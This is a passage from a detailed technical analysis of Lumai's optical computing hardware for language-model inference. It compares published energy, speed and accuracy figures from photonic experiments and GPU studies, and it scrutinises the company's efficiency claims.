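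Reading the weights from a separate memory chip is likely to cost much more than that. Na, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons*, give 3.4 pJ per bit for high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips use. An 8-bit weight then costs 27 pJ:

| Tokens that share each loading | Reading weights | Conversion | Total per multiply-add |
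|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,200 fJ | 10 fJ | 27,210 fJ |
| 100 | 272 fJ | 10 fJ | 282 fJ |
| 10,000 | 2.7 fJ | 10 fJ | 13 fJ |

The top row is decode with a single user. A GPU has to read the same weights from the same kind of memory, so the optics save almost nothing there. The bottom row is prefill of the 10,000-token contract, where reading the weights adds about a quarter to the conversion energy.

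Estimates of memory energy differ even more than those for converters. Anderson and colleagues assume 1 pJ per bit. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give 20–40 pJ per bit (1,300–2,600 pJ for 64 bits), but their figures come from a much older generation of chips. With those values, reading the weights would use more energy than conversion even with 10,000 tokens.

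The display also uses power while it holds a pattern. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) gives an upper limit of 3.8 watts for one micromirror chip. If such a chip could hold a whole tile and the lasers ran constantly at 8 billion lists a second, this would add 0.1 fJ per multiply-add. Anderson and colleagues list 0.002 fJ for a liquid-crystal display, although their stated power, pixel count and speed give 0.02 fJ. By any of these figures, the display adds little energy per multiply-add as long as the lasers are in steady use.

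### A model with 70 billion weights

They may not be busy for long, because changing the display takes time. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 16,700 tiles of 2,048 × 2,048. (The earlier count of 16,320 for Llama 3 70B covered only its layers.) A server with one display has to load all of them in turn to process even one token.

The table compares display speeds of ten thousand and ten million patterns a second, both with lasers that send 8 billion lists a second. The slower speed is that of the micromirrors in the patent application, and the faster one comes from the title of a conference abstract, *A 10 Megahertz Spatial Light Modulator*. Both are illustrative, since Lumai does not seem to have published the speed of Iris's display. A device with four million pixels that changes ten million times a second may not exist.

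| | 10,000 patterns a second | 10 million patterns a second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to load one tile | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Loading time for one sweep through the model | 1.67 seconds | 0.0017 seconds |
| Tokens the lasers could process while one tile loads | 800,000 | 800 |
| Total time for a 10,000-token contract | 1.69 seconds | 0.023 seconds |
| Share of the time that the lasers are working | 1% | 93% |

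With the slower display, one optical engine would take longer to process the contract than the 1.4 seconds the single GPU needed in the earlier example. The display would also use about 9 fJ per multiply-add, nearly as much as conversion, because it draws power throughout the sweep while the lasers operate for only 1% of it. These times leave out attention and everything else that runs electronically.

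An operator could keep the lasers busy half the time by sending 800,000 tokens, or 80 such contracts, through each tile together. One sweep would then take 3.3 seconds, and the engine would process about 240,000 tokens a second, over 30 times as many as the GPU. But every user would wait at least 3.3 seconds, plus the time it takes to collect 80 contracts. The KV cache for the 80 contracts would take up about 260 billion bytes, based on the sizes Patel and Singh calculate for Llama 3 70B. Lumai's speed and efficiency figures could therefore both be true but apply only to a very busy service.

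Memory bandwidth would limit a system with a faster display. Loading ten million tiles a second requires reading 42 trillion bytes of weights a second, but Bagchi and colleagues give the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU as 8 trillion bytes a second. With that memory, a sweep would take at least 9 milliseconds, however fast the display was.

The other solution is to give every tile its own display and never change what the display shows. This would remove the loading time and the energy used to read the weights from memory. But it would take 16,700 displays, which at 3.8 watts each would use 63 kilowatts before doing any work. Most would be idle at any moment unless the operator could keep a steady stream of tokens moving through all the layers.

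### Attention costs more

Users can share weights because everyone's tokens pass through the same weight matrices, but the matrices in attention come from each user's own prompt. The attention matrices hold lists called keys, which the model compares with each token, and lists called values, which it combines according to the results of those comparisons.

The lists are also short, with only 128 numbers for each attention head (one of the parallel units that do the comparing) in Llama 3. If a tile holds the keys of 2,048 tokens, the energy of reading each result is therefore spread over 128 multiply-adds rather than 2,048. With the same component energies as before, comparing tokens takes about 68 fJ per multiply-add and combining the values takes about 101 fJ. These figures are seven to ten times the figure for ordinary weights, and about the same as or higher than the 70 fJ that Tomich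 and colleagues assume for a GPU. Writing the keys and values onto the display would use additional energy.

Some designs avoid the slow display by using fast modulators for both matrices. *ENLighten* (2025) describes a chip of this kind, in which each modulated number is used in many multiplications at once. Anderson and colleagues assume similar hardware for attention, which they find still uses a lot of energy for the small amount of computing it does. They expect the problem to shrink in larger models, where attention is a smaller share of the computation, but they assume prompts of only about 2,000 tokens. For a 100,000-token prompt, attention would be most of the computation.

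Bagchi and colleagues compute attention electronically but use optics to speed up a related part of decode. For every new token, a GPU reads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. Their proposed machine, OptiDecode, instead stores each layer's inputs, which take half the space, and recalculates the keys and values with light. A GPU could also recalculate them, but for a model the size of GPT-3 this would take 79 times as long as reading the inputs. In their evaluation, OptiDecode makes attention in decode 1.92 to 1.99 times as fast, close to the maximum of 2.

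The method is an exception to the rule that optics suit prefill, but it probably wouldn't help the models that Lumai runs on Nova. It saves memory only if every attention head has its own keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, groups of eight heads share them, so each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token for keys and values, while its input has 8,192. Storing the inputs instead would quadruple the memory traffic.

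### What models of whole systems find

Several of these papers also estimate the energy or efficiency of a larger system. *Architecture-Level Modeling of Photonic Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Andrulis, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) covers memory most thoroughly. It models Albireo, a photonic chip design, connected to the main memory that Albireo's inventors had left out of their energy figures.

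| Study | System and task | Main estimate | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamerly and colleagues | Lens-based engine with weights sent as light pulses; image recognition | About 10 fJ per multiply-add, against 1,000 fJ for specialised chips of the time | Moving data in and out |
| Anderson and colleagues | Lens-based engine with fixed weights; language models | 140 times less energy than an A100 for a model with 530 billion weights | Converters |
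| Andrulis and colleagues | Photonic chip with main memory; image recognition | Sharing weights and keeping data on the chip cut energy by 67% | Main memory, at 75% |
| Tomich and colleagues | Photonic chip working with a GPU; prefill of Llama-7B and GPT-2 | Up to 50% less energy, but no gain in speed | Photonic multiplication and data movement |
| Na and colleagues | Array of light emitters and sensor pixels; GPT-3 | 74 TOPS/W, or 27 fJ per multiply-add | Digital-to-analogue converters |

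Anderson's 140-fold advantage is the most encouraging number for a company like Lumai, but it is an estimate for a much larger machine than Iris. The estimate assumes that every weight stays on a display permanently. The largest layer of the 530-billion-weight model would need 168 displays of 10 million pixels each. Anderson and colleagues conclude that an advantage of more than 100 times requires matrices of at least 10,000 × 10,000, about five times as wide as Iris's. When they let the machine reload its weights in pieces, the advantage grew with the size of the model up to a point, then shrank because the electronics had to send the same inputs again for every piece. They say that building an engine that is large, fast and efficient at once is an open challenge.

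The 50% saving in Tomich's simulation is a poor guide to Iris for the opposite reason. The simulated photonic chip handles only 20 products in parallel, and each multiply-add uses 40 fJ regardless of the size of the matrix. The GPU uses 70 fJ, so the simulation could not have shown a large saving in the arithmetic. But its result on speed may apply to Iris. The fastest arrangements often left the matrix multiplication on the GPU, and the researchers suspect that the photonic chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

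Na's figure of 74 TOPS/W probably leaves out the power used by memory. The chip would perform 12,600 trillion operations a second, so at that efficiency it would draw about 170 watts. Its converters would read 5.12 trillion bytes a second from high-bandwidth memory, which would take 139 watts at 3.4 pJ per bit. If the 170 watts included the memory, only 31 watts would be left for everything else, including the digital-to-analogue converters, which the team calls the most power-hungry component. Adding the memory's power to the 170 watts would reduce the efficiency to about 41 TOPS/W.

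Digital chips have improved while these papers were coming out. Hamerly and colleagues compared their 10 fJ with 1,000 fJ for the best specialised chips, while Anderson and colleagues used 300 fJ for digital hardware and Tomich and colleagues used 70 fJ. These figures cover different chips and levels of precision, so they don't form a proper trend, but Anderson and colleagues cite a tenfold improvement in digital efficiency every seven years. If GPUs have improved at that rate since the A100, a 2026 model would use about 40 fJ, and a 2,048-wide optical engine would have a fourfold advantage. That would save 75% of the energy used for arithmetic, less than Lumai's 90%, although better converters would narrow the gap.

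The studies disagree about what uses the most energy mainly because they include different parts of the system. Anderson and colleagues, whose weights never move, found that converters use the most. Chen, Najafi and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Bound Transformers*, also report that converters use a lot of energy in several earlier photonic chips. Andrulis and colleagues included main memory, which used little of the energy under cautious assumptions about future optical parts but 75% under optimistic ones. The review *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) warns that conversion and memory traffic can both use more energy than an efficient optical step.

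For an engine the size of Iris, whether loading weights or conversion uses more energy probably depends on how many tokens share each loading. At 27 pJ per weight for loading and 10 fJ for conversion, the two use the same energy at about 2,700 tokens. A server that handles short prompts one at a time would use most of its energy to read weights, which a GPU also has to do. A server that processes long documents, or many prompts together, would use most of its energy for conversion, where the engine's size gives Lumai its advantage.

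## What laboratory experiments have shown

Researchers have shown that lenses and displays can multiply matrices accurately enough for small neural networks, and that the light takes almost no energy. They have not shown that a complete free-space machine saves energy, because the main experiments left out the electronics around the optics. The most useful power figure for an optical processor running real AI models comes from Lightmatter, an American company whose processor guides light through chips. That processor was less efficient than a GPU. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory measurement of a large language model running on free-space optics.

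### Size and accuracy

Lumai's founders built their first optical multiplier before starting the company. Spall, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Fully reconfigurable coherent optical vector-matrix multiplication*, sent a laser beam to two displays in turn. A micromirror display encoded the input list in the beam, and a liquid-crystal display multiplied the inputs by the weights. Lenses then added up the products in each row, and a camera recorded the sums. At its largest size, 56 × 56, the device did more than 3,000 multiplications at once.

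Like the machine in the patent application, it used coherent light to represent negative numbers. To read the signs, the researchers moved a mirror back and forth and fitted a curve to the changing brightness, which is far too slow for a product. They tested the device with random numbers at four sizes:

| Length of list | Typical error, as a share of the largest possible result | Signal-to-noise ratio |
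|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.70% | 18.6 |
| 28 | 1.55% | 19.5 |
| 42 | 1.69% | 16.5 |
| 56 | 2.37% | 10.2 |

The signal-to-noise ratio here is the spread of the correct results divided by the typical error, so at a ratio of 10 the error is about a tenth of a typical result. Accuracy fell at 56 because each weight had only a few pixels. A display with more pixels would probably fix that.

Two years later, Spall, Guo and Lvovsky (2022) reported much smaller errors in *Hybrid training of optical neural networks*, the *Optica* paper mentioned earlier. The errors were 0.24% of the largest possible result for a 100 × 10 matrix and 0.36% for a 100 × 25 matrix. But these percentages make the machine look more accurate than it was. The weights were random numbers centred on zero, so most of the products cancelled out. A typical result was probably about 2.5% of the largest possible one, which would make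 the errors between a tenth and a seventh of a typical result.

Both Oxford machines used coherent light, whereas Iris represents numbers by brightness. An experiment at Cornell University is closer to Iris in this respect. In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used the screen of a Google Pixel phone as the light source and a liquid-crystal display for the weights. They lined up 711 × 711 pixels on the screen with the same number on the display, which gave 505,521 multiplications at once. Earlier optical neural networks worked with lists of at most 64 numbers.

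The Cornell team used all 505,521 pixels for a single dot product, which is the sum that one row of a matrix produces. They then dimmed the light to see how little they could use:

| Photons per multiplication | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 6% |
| 0.1 | Less than 1% |
| 2 or more | About 0.2% |

Less than one photon per multiplication can be enough because the detector only has to measure the total. At 0.001 photons per multiplication, about 500 photons reach the detector. By the square-root rule, that gives an error of about 4.5%, close to the measured 6%. Above two photons per multiplication, more light did not reduce the error. The team suspected that imperfect alignment and light leaking between neighbouring pixels caused the remaining error of 0.2%, which corresponds to about 9 bits of precision.

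Iris could not use so little light per multiplication, because its rows are much shorter. Getting 500 photons from a row of 2,048 takes about 0.25 photons per multiplication. That is still only about a ten-thousandth of a femtojoule, so the experiment is good evidence that the light reaching the detectors need not carry much energy.

The low-light tests are weaker evidence about a whole machine. They used one very sensitive detector, which could read only one dot product at a time. The team also dimmed the screen with filters, which wasted most of its light. The team counted the light that reached the detector, not the electricity that the phone, the display and the computer used.

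The Cornell experiment beat the Oxford record of 56 within a year. At Harold's figure of 2,048 × 2,048, Iris would have eight times as many weights as the Cornell experiment.

### Multiplying by many lists at once

The machines described so far multiply one list at a time by a matrix. *Fully parallel optical matrix-matrix multiplication* (Zhang, Yan and Wang, 2023) proposes a way to multiply two whole matrices in one flash. Each row of the first matrix gets its own pattern of phase shifts, which in effect tilts its light at a different angle. The rows overlap on the display that holds the second matrix, and a lens focuses the light from each row to a different place on the camera. In prefill, each row could be a token, so one flash would process many tokens.

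The 2023 paper, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was purely theoretical. *Direct tensor processing with coherent light*, published in *Nature Photonics* in November 2025, reported the experiment. By then Zhang was at Aalto University in Finland. In Aalto University's *AI at the speed of light just became a possibility*, Zhang estimates that integrating the method into major companies' platforms will take three to five years.

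The method would save time more than energy, because the electronics still have to convert every input and result once, as they do when the lists go through one by one. The method also needs coherent light, so Lumai probably could not add it to Iris without redesigning the optics.

### Which models have run

Most optical experiments use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The network has to say which digit each image shows.

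| Experiment | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2022, one optical layer | 5,000 | 88.0% |
| Oxford 2022, one optical and one digital layer | 5,000 | 92.7% |
| Oxford 2022, one optical layer with complex-valued weights | 5,000 | 92.6% |
| Cornell 2021, at 3.2 photons per multiplication | 130 | About 99% |

The Oxford team shrank the images to 10 × 10 pixels to fit the machine, and digital versions of the three networks did only slightly better, at 89.9%, 93.2% and 93.8%. With twice as much training, the digital versions reached 91.8%, 95.7% and 94.8%. The Cornell network matched its digital version at 99%, but the test used only 130 images, so that score means about one mistake and the true accuracy could easily be as low as 96%.

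Newer machines have exceeded the Oxford accuracies. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) reported in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* that a photonic chip in a standard rack reached 98.1% on the full MNIST test set. The same chip reached only 72.0% on 400 images from CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs. MNIST is so easy that a good score is little evidence that a machine can run a language model.

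*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of free-space machine that Microsoft researchers built. Light from 16 tiny LEDs passes through a display to 16 detectors, then analogue electronics do the non-linear step and send the result back to the LEDs. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the values settle on an answer after about nine loops. The machine converts them to digital form only at the end, which avoids most of the conversion that Iris has to do.

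The prototype holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small models one after another. It classified MNIST digits and pictures of clothing, and fitted two simple curves. But an ordinary computer first reduced each 784-pixel image to 16 numbers, which takes 12,544 multiplications. Nine passes through the 256 weights take another 2,304, so the optics did only about 15% of the multiplying. The method also works only for models that, unlike Llama, are designed to settle in this way.

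Lightmatter has run the widest range of models. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), its processor ran three well-known kinds of AI model without modification:

- ResNet, which recognises images
- BERT, an early language model that Google developed for analysing text
- A system from DeepMind that learns to play Atari video games

Lightmatter says its processor's accuracy approached that of 32-bit digital computers. The processor also wrote text in the style of Shakespeare and classified film reviews, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. No optical experiment before 2025 in this section covered nearly as wide a range of tasks. But the result does not carry over directly to Iris, because Lightmatter's processor uses integrated photonics and, as Meyer and colleagues describe it, performs addition electronically.

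The experiment behind Anderson and colleagues' energy estimates is the closest free-space optics has come to a language model test. Their GPT-2-like model had 12 layers and worked with lists of 768 numbers. Their optical machine was too small and slow to run it, so they used light to compute only a sample of dot products from different parts of the model. They used plenty of light and averaged several runs of each dot product, so that only the machine's systematic errors remained.

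The researchers then added errors of the same size to a digital simulation of the whole model. The simulated model predicted text almost as well as it did without the errors, and errors in attention affected it less than errors in the other layers. This suggests that a language model can work with imperfect optics. But the optical machine itself never produced a sentence, and averaging several runs takes time and energy that the operator of a commercial server would want to save.

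If Iris Nova runs the two Llama models as Lumai says in *A first for optical compute* (2026), it is far ahead of any published free-space experiment.

### Errors that training can and cannot remove

Lumai's customers will mostly want to run models that somebody has already trained on GPUs. Optical machines often do worse with such models than simulations predict, because each machine has its own dust, misalignments and uneven pixels. *Hybrid training of optical neural networks* addresses this by running the optical machine during training, so that the weights adapt to its faults. Spall and colleagues added artificial errors to the weights of their simplest network and compared the two kinds of training:

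| Added error | Accuracy after training on a simulator | Accuracy after training on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Fixed offsets, at a 20% noise level | 72.8% | Little change |
| Fixed scaling errors, at a 50% noise level | 80.6% | Little change |
| Errors that change at every update, at a 30% noise level | About 69% | About 69% |

Training Llama on Iris is not practical, so Iris has to be accurate enough without it. Newer experiments give mixed evidence on whether this is realistic. Microsoft's team trained its models on a detailed simulation of its machine, and the machine gave the same answer as the simulation for 99.8% of images. Lightmatter used models trained in the ordinary way. But *TRON* (2026), about a different type of optical network, reports a large gap between simulation and hardware, which the researchers could close only by training on the hardware.

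The last row of the table may be the most relevant to Iris. In the Oxford machine, neighbouring pixels affected one another, and the resulting error changed whenever the weights changed. To limit this error, the team recalibrated after every 50 updates, which would be about once every eight seconds at the machine's full speed. An Iris server running a large model has to change its weights thousands of times per prompt. However, a finished model reuses the same weights, so Lumai could measure the error for each tile in advance and correct it, as long as the optics do not drift.

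Errors also build up from layer to layer. In *Training neural networks with end-to-end optical backpropagation*, Spall, Guo and Lvovsky (2023) achieved Lumai's original goal of training a network with light, using rubidium vapour for the non-linear step. The tiny network, with five neurons in its middle layer, sorted points on a plane into two groups. With no conversion between the layers, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 14.9 in the first layer to 7.1 in the second. Iris returns to digital numbers after each multiplication, so the signal does not fade, but errors from one layer still pass into the next, and Llama 3 8B has 32 layers.

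Cutting a matrix into tiles can increase the error. Random errors partly cancel when the electronics add up the tiles' partial results, but systematic errors do not. Meyer's chip takes only 9 inputs at a time, so each output of the last layer of its CIFAR-10 network, which has 8,192 inputs, is the sum of 911 partial results. Running that layer digitally raised the accuracy by 6%. An engine with 2,048 inputs would need only four partial results, which is an advantage of Lumai's design.

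None of these experiments tested stability over months. Meyer and colleagues ran their chip for two hours, and its error stayed within 1.1% of the average. Servers normally run for years, next to fans and other hot machines. Iris should be less sensitive to movement than the Oxford machines because it uses brightness, and Kalinin and colleagues consider such designs fundamentally easier to manufacture.

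### How much energy complete systems used

The published efficiency figures differ by a factor of almost a million, mainly because they cover different parts of the machine:

| System | TOPS/W | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell 2021 | 20,000 | Estimate for a future system with all its electronics |
| Microsoft 2025 | 500 | Projection for a machine with 100 million weights |
| Oxford 2020 | 100 | Estimate for the light alone, in a faster version of the device |
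| Lightmatter 2025 | 0.82 | Electrical and optical power of the working processor |
| Meyer and colleagues 2026 | 0.022 | Projected power of the existing 9 × 3 chip and its electronics |

The Oxford estimate does not support the 100 TOPS/W that Lumai now advertises for Iris, although the two figures are equal. Spall and colleagues assumed a billion operations a second and 100 outputs with a hundred-millionth of a watt of light each, and allowed for losses. They left out the power used by the displays, the camera and the computer. If the micromirror display alone drew 3.8 watts, the upper limit mentioned in the previous section, the efficiency would fall to about 0.0003 TOPS/W. The researchers also compared their result with digital devices that perform a billion operations per joule. Anderson's figure for the A100, a GPU from the same year, is several thousand times higher.

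The Cornell measurement of light is more solid, although its figures appear inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report that classifying a digit with 99% accuracy took about 1 picojoule of detected light. Their network does 89,400 multiplications per digit, which at 3.2 photons each comes to only about 0.1 picojoules. Either amount is tiny compared with the energy the phone used. If its screen drew one watt and showed 60 patterns a second, each pattern would take about 17 billion picojoules.

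Each module that Microsoft proposes would hold 4 million weights, about as many as one Iris tile. Microsoft projects that 25 modules would draw 800 watts and perform 400,000 trillion operations a second, but it assumes that the optics run at 2 gigahertz, ten times the bandwidth of the LEDs in the prototype. It also assumes that the weights stay in place and the numbers stay analogue from one step to the next, neither of which is likely when Iris runs a large Llama model.

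Lightmatter's figure is the most useful because it includes electronics and comes from a processor that ran recognisable AI models. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations a second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is about 9 million times as fast as the Oxford machine of 2022, which performed 7.2 million operations a second. The power figure is for one processor, and a Lightmatter server holds up to eight, plus two ordinary Intel processors.

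Meyer and colleagues compare the 0.82 TOPS/W of Lightmatter's optical processor with 5.65 TOPS/W for Nvidia's H200, a recent GPU. The comparison is unfair to Lightmatter because Nvidia's figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and includes the speedup from skipping zeros, whereas Lightmatter used a 16-bit format. Halving the GPU's figure once for each difference gives about 1.4 TOPS/W, which is still higher than Lightmatter's. Lightmatter now concentrates on using light to connect chips.

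These results do not rule out a large saving for Iris, because the chips are much smaller than Iris's engine. According to Physics World, Lightmatter's team thinks its design could grow to 512 × 512 units, a sixteenth of Iris's size.

Meyer's chip can be used to estimate roughly how efficiency would improve with size. It has 12 channels (9 inputs and 3 outputs) for 27 multiplications, or 2.25 per channel. A 2,048 × 2,048 engine has 4,096 channels for 4.2 million multiplications, or 1,024 per channel. If the electronics used the same energy per channel, the efficiency would rise from 0.022 to about 10 TOPS/W. That is a tenth of what Lumai advertises, but about 3.5 times the H200's 8-bit figure without the shortcut, so arithmetic would use roughly 70% less energy than on the H200. Converters designed for a product should be more efficient than the general-purpose board that Meyer's team used,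 but this calculation leaves out the energy needed to load weights from memory.

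## Lumai's performance figures, set against measurements of GPU inference

Lumai's figure of 90% less power is plausible for prefill, at least against an older GPU, but published measurements give little reason to expect such a cut across a whole data centre. Lumai attributes only one of its figures to a test of an existing server, the claim that Iris Nova does about 10 times as much computing per watt as a GPU on prefill. Estimates of prefill's share of inference energy range from almost nothing to about 80%. Even at 80%, a tenfold improvement in prefill efficiency would save 72% of inference energy.

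### The April 2026 demonstration

Lumai launched Iris Nova on 28 April 2026 as the first optical computer to run language models with billions of weights in real time. According to the launch release (Lumai, 2026), the models were Llama 8B and Llama 70B.

Lumai does not seem to have published the numbers a buyer would need most: how many tokens Nova processes per second, how many watts it draws, how accurate its answers are, and how many requests it handles at once (the batch size). "Real time" has no agreed meaning. A server generating ten tokens a second would produce text faster than most people read, but the single GPU in the earlier example generates 50.

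Energy per token is power divided by speed. A 1,000-watt server uses 100 joules per token at 10 tokens a second, and 0.1 joules per token at 10,000 tokens a second. Lumai could fairly describe either speed as real time.

Studies of GPUs usually go into more detail. In *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 70B with a simulator they had checked against real hardware. They looked at the wait for the first token, the time for each later token and total throughput, with short and long prompts and every batch size that fitted into memory. Settings that shorten the wait often reduce throughput, so a speed figure is hard to interpret without the batch size.

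GPU measurements also give an idea of what Nova would have to achieve. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to measurements on Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*. They estimate that the H100 uses 88.8 joules to process a 5,000-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.018 joules per token. If Nova drew 1,000 watts (an illustrative figure), it would have to process about 560,000 prompt tokens a second to use a tenth as much energy per token.

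The model's layers fill 1,664 tiles, so the optics would have to make about 940 million passes a second to reach that speed. A single engine could do this at a clock speed of just under 1 gigahertz if it never had to wait for its display or electronics.

### What Lumai has claimed, and compared with what

Lumai's claims appear on an old version of its website, *Our advancements unleash the next wave of AI possibilities*, in the launch release, and in its June blog post *Light over silicon*. Burr, its head of product, made narrower claims in *What Happens in Prefill?* (2026) and *The Matrix Math That's Breaking Your Inference Stack* (2026). The most recent claims are in Lumai's *The Next AI Infrastructure Challenge Is Before the First Token* (2026) and in the November release that Photonics Online reprinted.

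| Date | Claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "Roadmap to 50x performance" | "existing solutions" |
| April 2025 | "90% reduction in energy & 10% of total cost of ownership" | Not stated |
| 28 April 2026 | "up to 90% lower energy consumption" | "conventional architectures" |
| 9 June 2026 | "10x reduction in energy per inference" | "GPU-only equivalents" |
| 22 July 2026 | "roughly 10x more compute per watt" on prefill | "GPU-based equivalents" |
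| 2 September 2026 | "roughly 10x lower energy per inference" on prefill-heavy work | "GPU-based equivalents" |
| 10 September 2026 | "approximately 10× more compute per watt" on prefill, in Lumai's tests of Nova | "GPU-based equivalents" |
| 3 November 2026 | "lower data center power consumption by 90%" | Not stated |
| 3 November 2026 | "50x higher processing speeds" | Not stated |
| 3 November 2026 | "at least 16x better energy efficiency per inference", with silicon doing decode | "silicon-only systems" |
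| 3 November 2026 | Total cost of ownership "around one-tenth" | "conventional GPU architectures" |

Lumai doesn't specify the GPU model, number format, batch size or prompt length in any of these claims.

Ten times more computing per watt and 90% less energy are the same improvement, as long as both refer to the same work. Between July and September Lumai limited the claim to prefill, which makes it much easier to believe. The September release refers readers to a white paper on prefill for more detail. In November, eight weeks later, Lumai applied the 90% to the power consumption of data centres, without limiting it to prefill, and added the 16-fold figure. It isn't clear what justified these changes.

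The claim of 50 times the speed probably refers to a later server. Lumai's current home page, *The future of AI acceleration*, describes "a roadmap from 4x to 50x the performance", so the first products may be closer to 4 times. But on another page of the site, *The Power Of Optical Compute*, Lumai uses the present tense and says that data "is processed at least 50x faster and 90% more efficiently than today's solutions". Lumai presumably means 90% less energy. Taken literally, 90% more efficient means 1.9 times as efficient, which saves only 47% of the energy.

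A prefill server that was 50 times as fast would shorten the wait for the first word far more than it would shorten the whole job. In the earlier example, the wait would fall from 1.4 seconds to about 0.03, while the time for the whole job would fall from 3.4 seconds to just over 2.

The time spent sending data over the network could offset some of the gain. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), a study of how to schedule AI agents' requests, found that with inputs of tens of thousands of tokens, sending the KV cache between GPUs takes little time compared with prefill. If prefill became 50 times as fast, sending the cache would take longer than prefill. The 70-billion-weight model's cache for the contract is about 3.3 billion bytes, which would take 66 milliseconds to send at 400 gigabits a second, compared with 28 milliseconds for prefill. The server could reduce this delay by sending each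 layer's results while it calculates the next.

Lumai has published less to support its cost claim than its energy claim, and has not published a price for Nova. Saving electricity would not be enough to cut the cost to one-tenth of a GPU system's. If hardware accounted for 70% of the cost of owning a GPU system, free electricity would still leave that 70%, so Iris would also have to cost at most a seventh as much to buy as the GPU hardware. Lumai says its optical components are cheaper than silicon, but it also says in *Light over silicon* that attaching optical fibres with the necessary precision can take 100 to 1,000 times as long as the usual ways of connecting chips. Lumai expects the wider photonics industry to solve this manufacturing problem.

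### Nova, Aura and Tetra

Customers can evaluate Iris Nova now, but Iris Aura and Iris Tetra are still planned. According to the June roadmap, Nova uses separate photonic components, and Aura will move toward integrated photonic devices within about two years, or by around mid-2028. Tetra is due in 2029, and Lumai describes it only as "a more comprehensive and complete solution".

Lumai's product page lists "up to 100 TOPS per Watt" under a heading for Aura and Tetra. The figure does not describe Nova. In their August 2026 review of AI hardware, Patel and Singh call photonic computing promising but "not yet production-ready at frontier scale".

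Lumai also advertises 1 exaOPS in 10 kilowatts. An exaOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so:

```
10^18 operations per second / 10,000 watts  =  10^14 operations per second per watt

=  100 TOPS/W
```

The two figures match because they are the same claim, so the second adds no evidence for the first. "Up to 100 TOPS/W" could refer to the optical engine alone, but the power for a 10-kilowatt deployment should also cover memory, processors and fans.

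The engine that Bagchi and colleagues designed gives a rough check on whether everything would fit within the power budget. It performs 67,000 trillion operations a second, so 15 engines would reach 1 exaOPS and each could use about 670 watts. The converters, amplifiers and on-chip memory would take 330 watts of that. Reading weights at 8 trillion bytes a second would take another 220 watts, based on the earlier estimate of memory energy. This leaves about 120 watts per engine for attention, the non-linear steps, the control electronics and the fans, which is tight but not physically impossible.

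### How GPUs divide their energy between prefill and decode

*The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that a GPU draws more power during prefill than during decode, but for less time. The share of the total energy each phase uses depends mainly on the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that with short prompts, decode used nearly all the energy, and total energy rose almost linearly with the length of the answer. An ordinary chat, with a one-line question and a few paragraphs of reply, is close to this case, so a better prefill server would save almost no energy there.

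Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, measured much longer prompts. They ran a Mistral model with 119 billion weights, of which it uses 6 billion for each token, on two Nvidia H200 GPUs. Every prompt began with a random number, so that the server could not reuse work from an earlier one. They then fitted a formula to the energy they had measured. With one request at a time, and leaving out a fixed overhead, the formula gives these shares for prefill:

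| Length of prompt | 500-token answer | 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 12% | 3% |
| 100,000 tokens | 65% | 32% |
| 200,000 tokens | 80% | 51% |

The share rises quickly because attention compares every token of the prompt with the ones before it, so doubling the prompt quadruples that part of the work.

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimated the energy of three requests to Llama 3.1 8B, each with a 247-token answer. They took the lengths from a study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In that study, the median request from Copilot's coding agent had a 68,000-token prompt. The service had already processed about 63,000 of those tokens in earlier requests and saved the results, a technique called prefix caching.

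| Prompt | Prefill | Decode | Prefill's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens, none cached | 89 J | 49 J | 64% |
| 68,000 tokens, none cached | 1,208 J | 580 J | 68% |
| 68,000 tokens, 63,000 cached | 89 J | 580 J | 13% |

Caching removes 93% of the prefill energy, but decode still has to read the stored results for all 68,000 tokens each time it generates a new token.

Krupp's formula gives prefill 12% of the energy for a 10,000-token prompt, while Pizzini Cavagna's gives it 64% for a prompt half as long. The difference is most likely due to batch size. Excluding KV cache reads, each new token takes 0.025 joules in Pizzini Cavagna's estimate and about 2 joules in Krupp's. Reading the weights of Llama 3.1 8B from memory once should take about 0.4 joules, so the lower figure makes sense only if at least 17 requests shared each reading. A busy commercial service also shares each reading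 among many requests, so the 64% may be closer to normal operation than the 12%.

However, *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports the opposite effect, with larger batches increasing decode's share. Short prompts could explain this, because batching also makes prefill more efficient when a single prompt is too short to keep the GPU busy. Batching also helps decode only in part, because requests can share the weights but not their KV caches. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes how these caches grow with both the batch size and the length of the text.

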